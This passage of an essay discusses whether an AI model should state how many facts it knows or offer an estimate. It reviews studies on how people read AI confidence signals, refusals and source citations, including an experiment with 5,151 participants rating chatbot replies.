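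A good reply could give both the reason for not stating a total and a test score: "There is no agreed way to count facts, so I can't give you a meaningful total. On one published test of factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in July 2026. Results vary by subject, so if you tell me what you need to know about, I'll suggest how to check my answers." If the assistant has no score from a reliable source, it should leave out the second sentence.

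### Whether to offer an estimate

Arguably, an assistant should still offer a rough total. The user may only want to know whether the answer is in the thousands or the billions, and they can't learn that from a refusal. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and in its document it counts some evasive replies as violations. Users can also correct an estimate if its assumptions are stated. For example, someone who thinks a fact takes up 40 bits instead of 20 can halve the result. Even a loose upper limit can show that a much larger claim is false.

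The objection is that a hedged answer can be right only if the quantity has a true value. Nobody has counted how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, but the area of the state and the size of a penny determine the answer. Nothing similar determines how many facts a model knows. Models are also poor at giving ranges for quantities that do have a true value. In Hobor and colleagues' study, the models' 95% ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time. Finally, a number is easier to remember and repeat than the assumptions behind it, so a user who reads that GPT-5.5 knows at most 75 billion facts might tell a colleague that it knows 75 billion.

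These objections are much weaker for a figure that exists but is undisclosed. An estimate of GPT-5.5's parameter count could be checked if OpenAI published the number, so an assistant can reasonably pass on an outside estimate with its source and margin of error. The case against offering a number by default is stronger for the total number of facts. If the user still asks for a sense of scale, the assistant can give the ceiling and label it as one.

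This compromise still depends on users noticing the caveat and giving it enough weight. Research on how people read an AI's confidence gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### What people take from an answer

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People saw answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with the model's explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought people's judgments closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The benefit of rewording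 is limited by how well the model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are right.

People also judge an AI's confidence by cues other than its words. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied how people infer it from the AI's speed and apparent skill. Both cues could mislead a user who asks for a total, because a language model can write an invented total as quickly as a documented one, and its skill at other tasks is no evidence that it has counted anything.

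An AI system's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those who received no explanation averaged 5.88 when the system's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and people remained quite confident even when the system's certainty was low.

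### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* They began in March 2025 by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showing them designs for confidence indicators, such as "high confidence" or "85%" below a chatbot's reply.

All eight young people interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to estimate how common each reading is, but the disagreement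 shows that "85% confident" needs an explanation.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the reply was either right or wrong. In the wrong reply about the snake plant, for instance, the chatbot recommended watering it every day.

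A control group saw only the reply, and another group also saw source icons. The other four groups saw a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the reply itself, accompanied by source icons. The researchers added these signs to both right and wrong replies, so high confidence did not indicate which replies were right.

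People then rated the reply's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The averages below cover the four groups that saw a sign of confidence.

| Replies | Average rating |
|---|---|
| With high confidence | 3.77 |
| With low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 3.62 |

A meaningless sign of confidence therefore affected the ratings as much as whether the reply was true. Both effects were small, about a sixth of the typical variation between people. The second row matters most for the dispute over estimates, because replies marked as low in confidence still scored well above the midpoint of 3. A warning attached to a doubtful number may therefore do little to stop people from believing it.

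The form of the indicator made little difference. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust, slightly below labels and source icons. Lower trust may have been appropriate, since many of the replies were wrong. People rated the medical replies as less accurate than the others, whichever indicator they saw.

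The researchers then revealed whether the reply was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on another 5-point scale when the reply was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer mattered. Across all replies, right and wrong, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence.

Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots may do better to err on the side of low confidence, because people lose more trust after confident errors. The evidence for this is weak. The difference was about 0.15 points, only a tenth of the fall in trust that a wrong answer caused, and some of it may arise because people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose. Understating confidence also makes people doubt correct answers.

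The experiment measured people's opinions about a screenshot, not how they use answers to their own questions. Participants couldn't check the reply or learn over many conversations whether the indicator was reliable, and people might pay more attention to one that had proved accurate. Each topic had only one question, and no question was about the chatbot itself.

### Refusals and sources

An assistant that refuses when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer, but users may not draw that conclusion. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared reactions in five groups, including some whose AI system refused to answer certain questions. People did not appear to see more confidence in the definite answers of systems that sometimes refused. Explaining the refusals also did not reliably change how confident the system seemed when it refused. These were additional analyses,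 and the lack of a clear effect does not prove that there is none. Still, they give no reason to expect users to trust an assistant's other figures more because it declines to count the facts it knows.

Naming a source gives users a way to check an answer. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 95% reported checking the answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. People may overstate how often they check, and the researchers cite earlier work in which users often ignored links to sources. But a user who does want to check can look up a named test, and has nothing to look up if the model only claims to know 1.2 billion facts.
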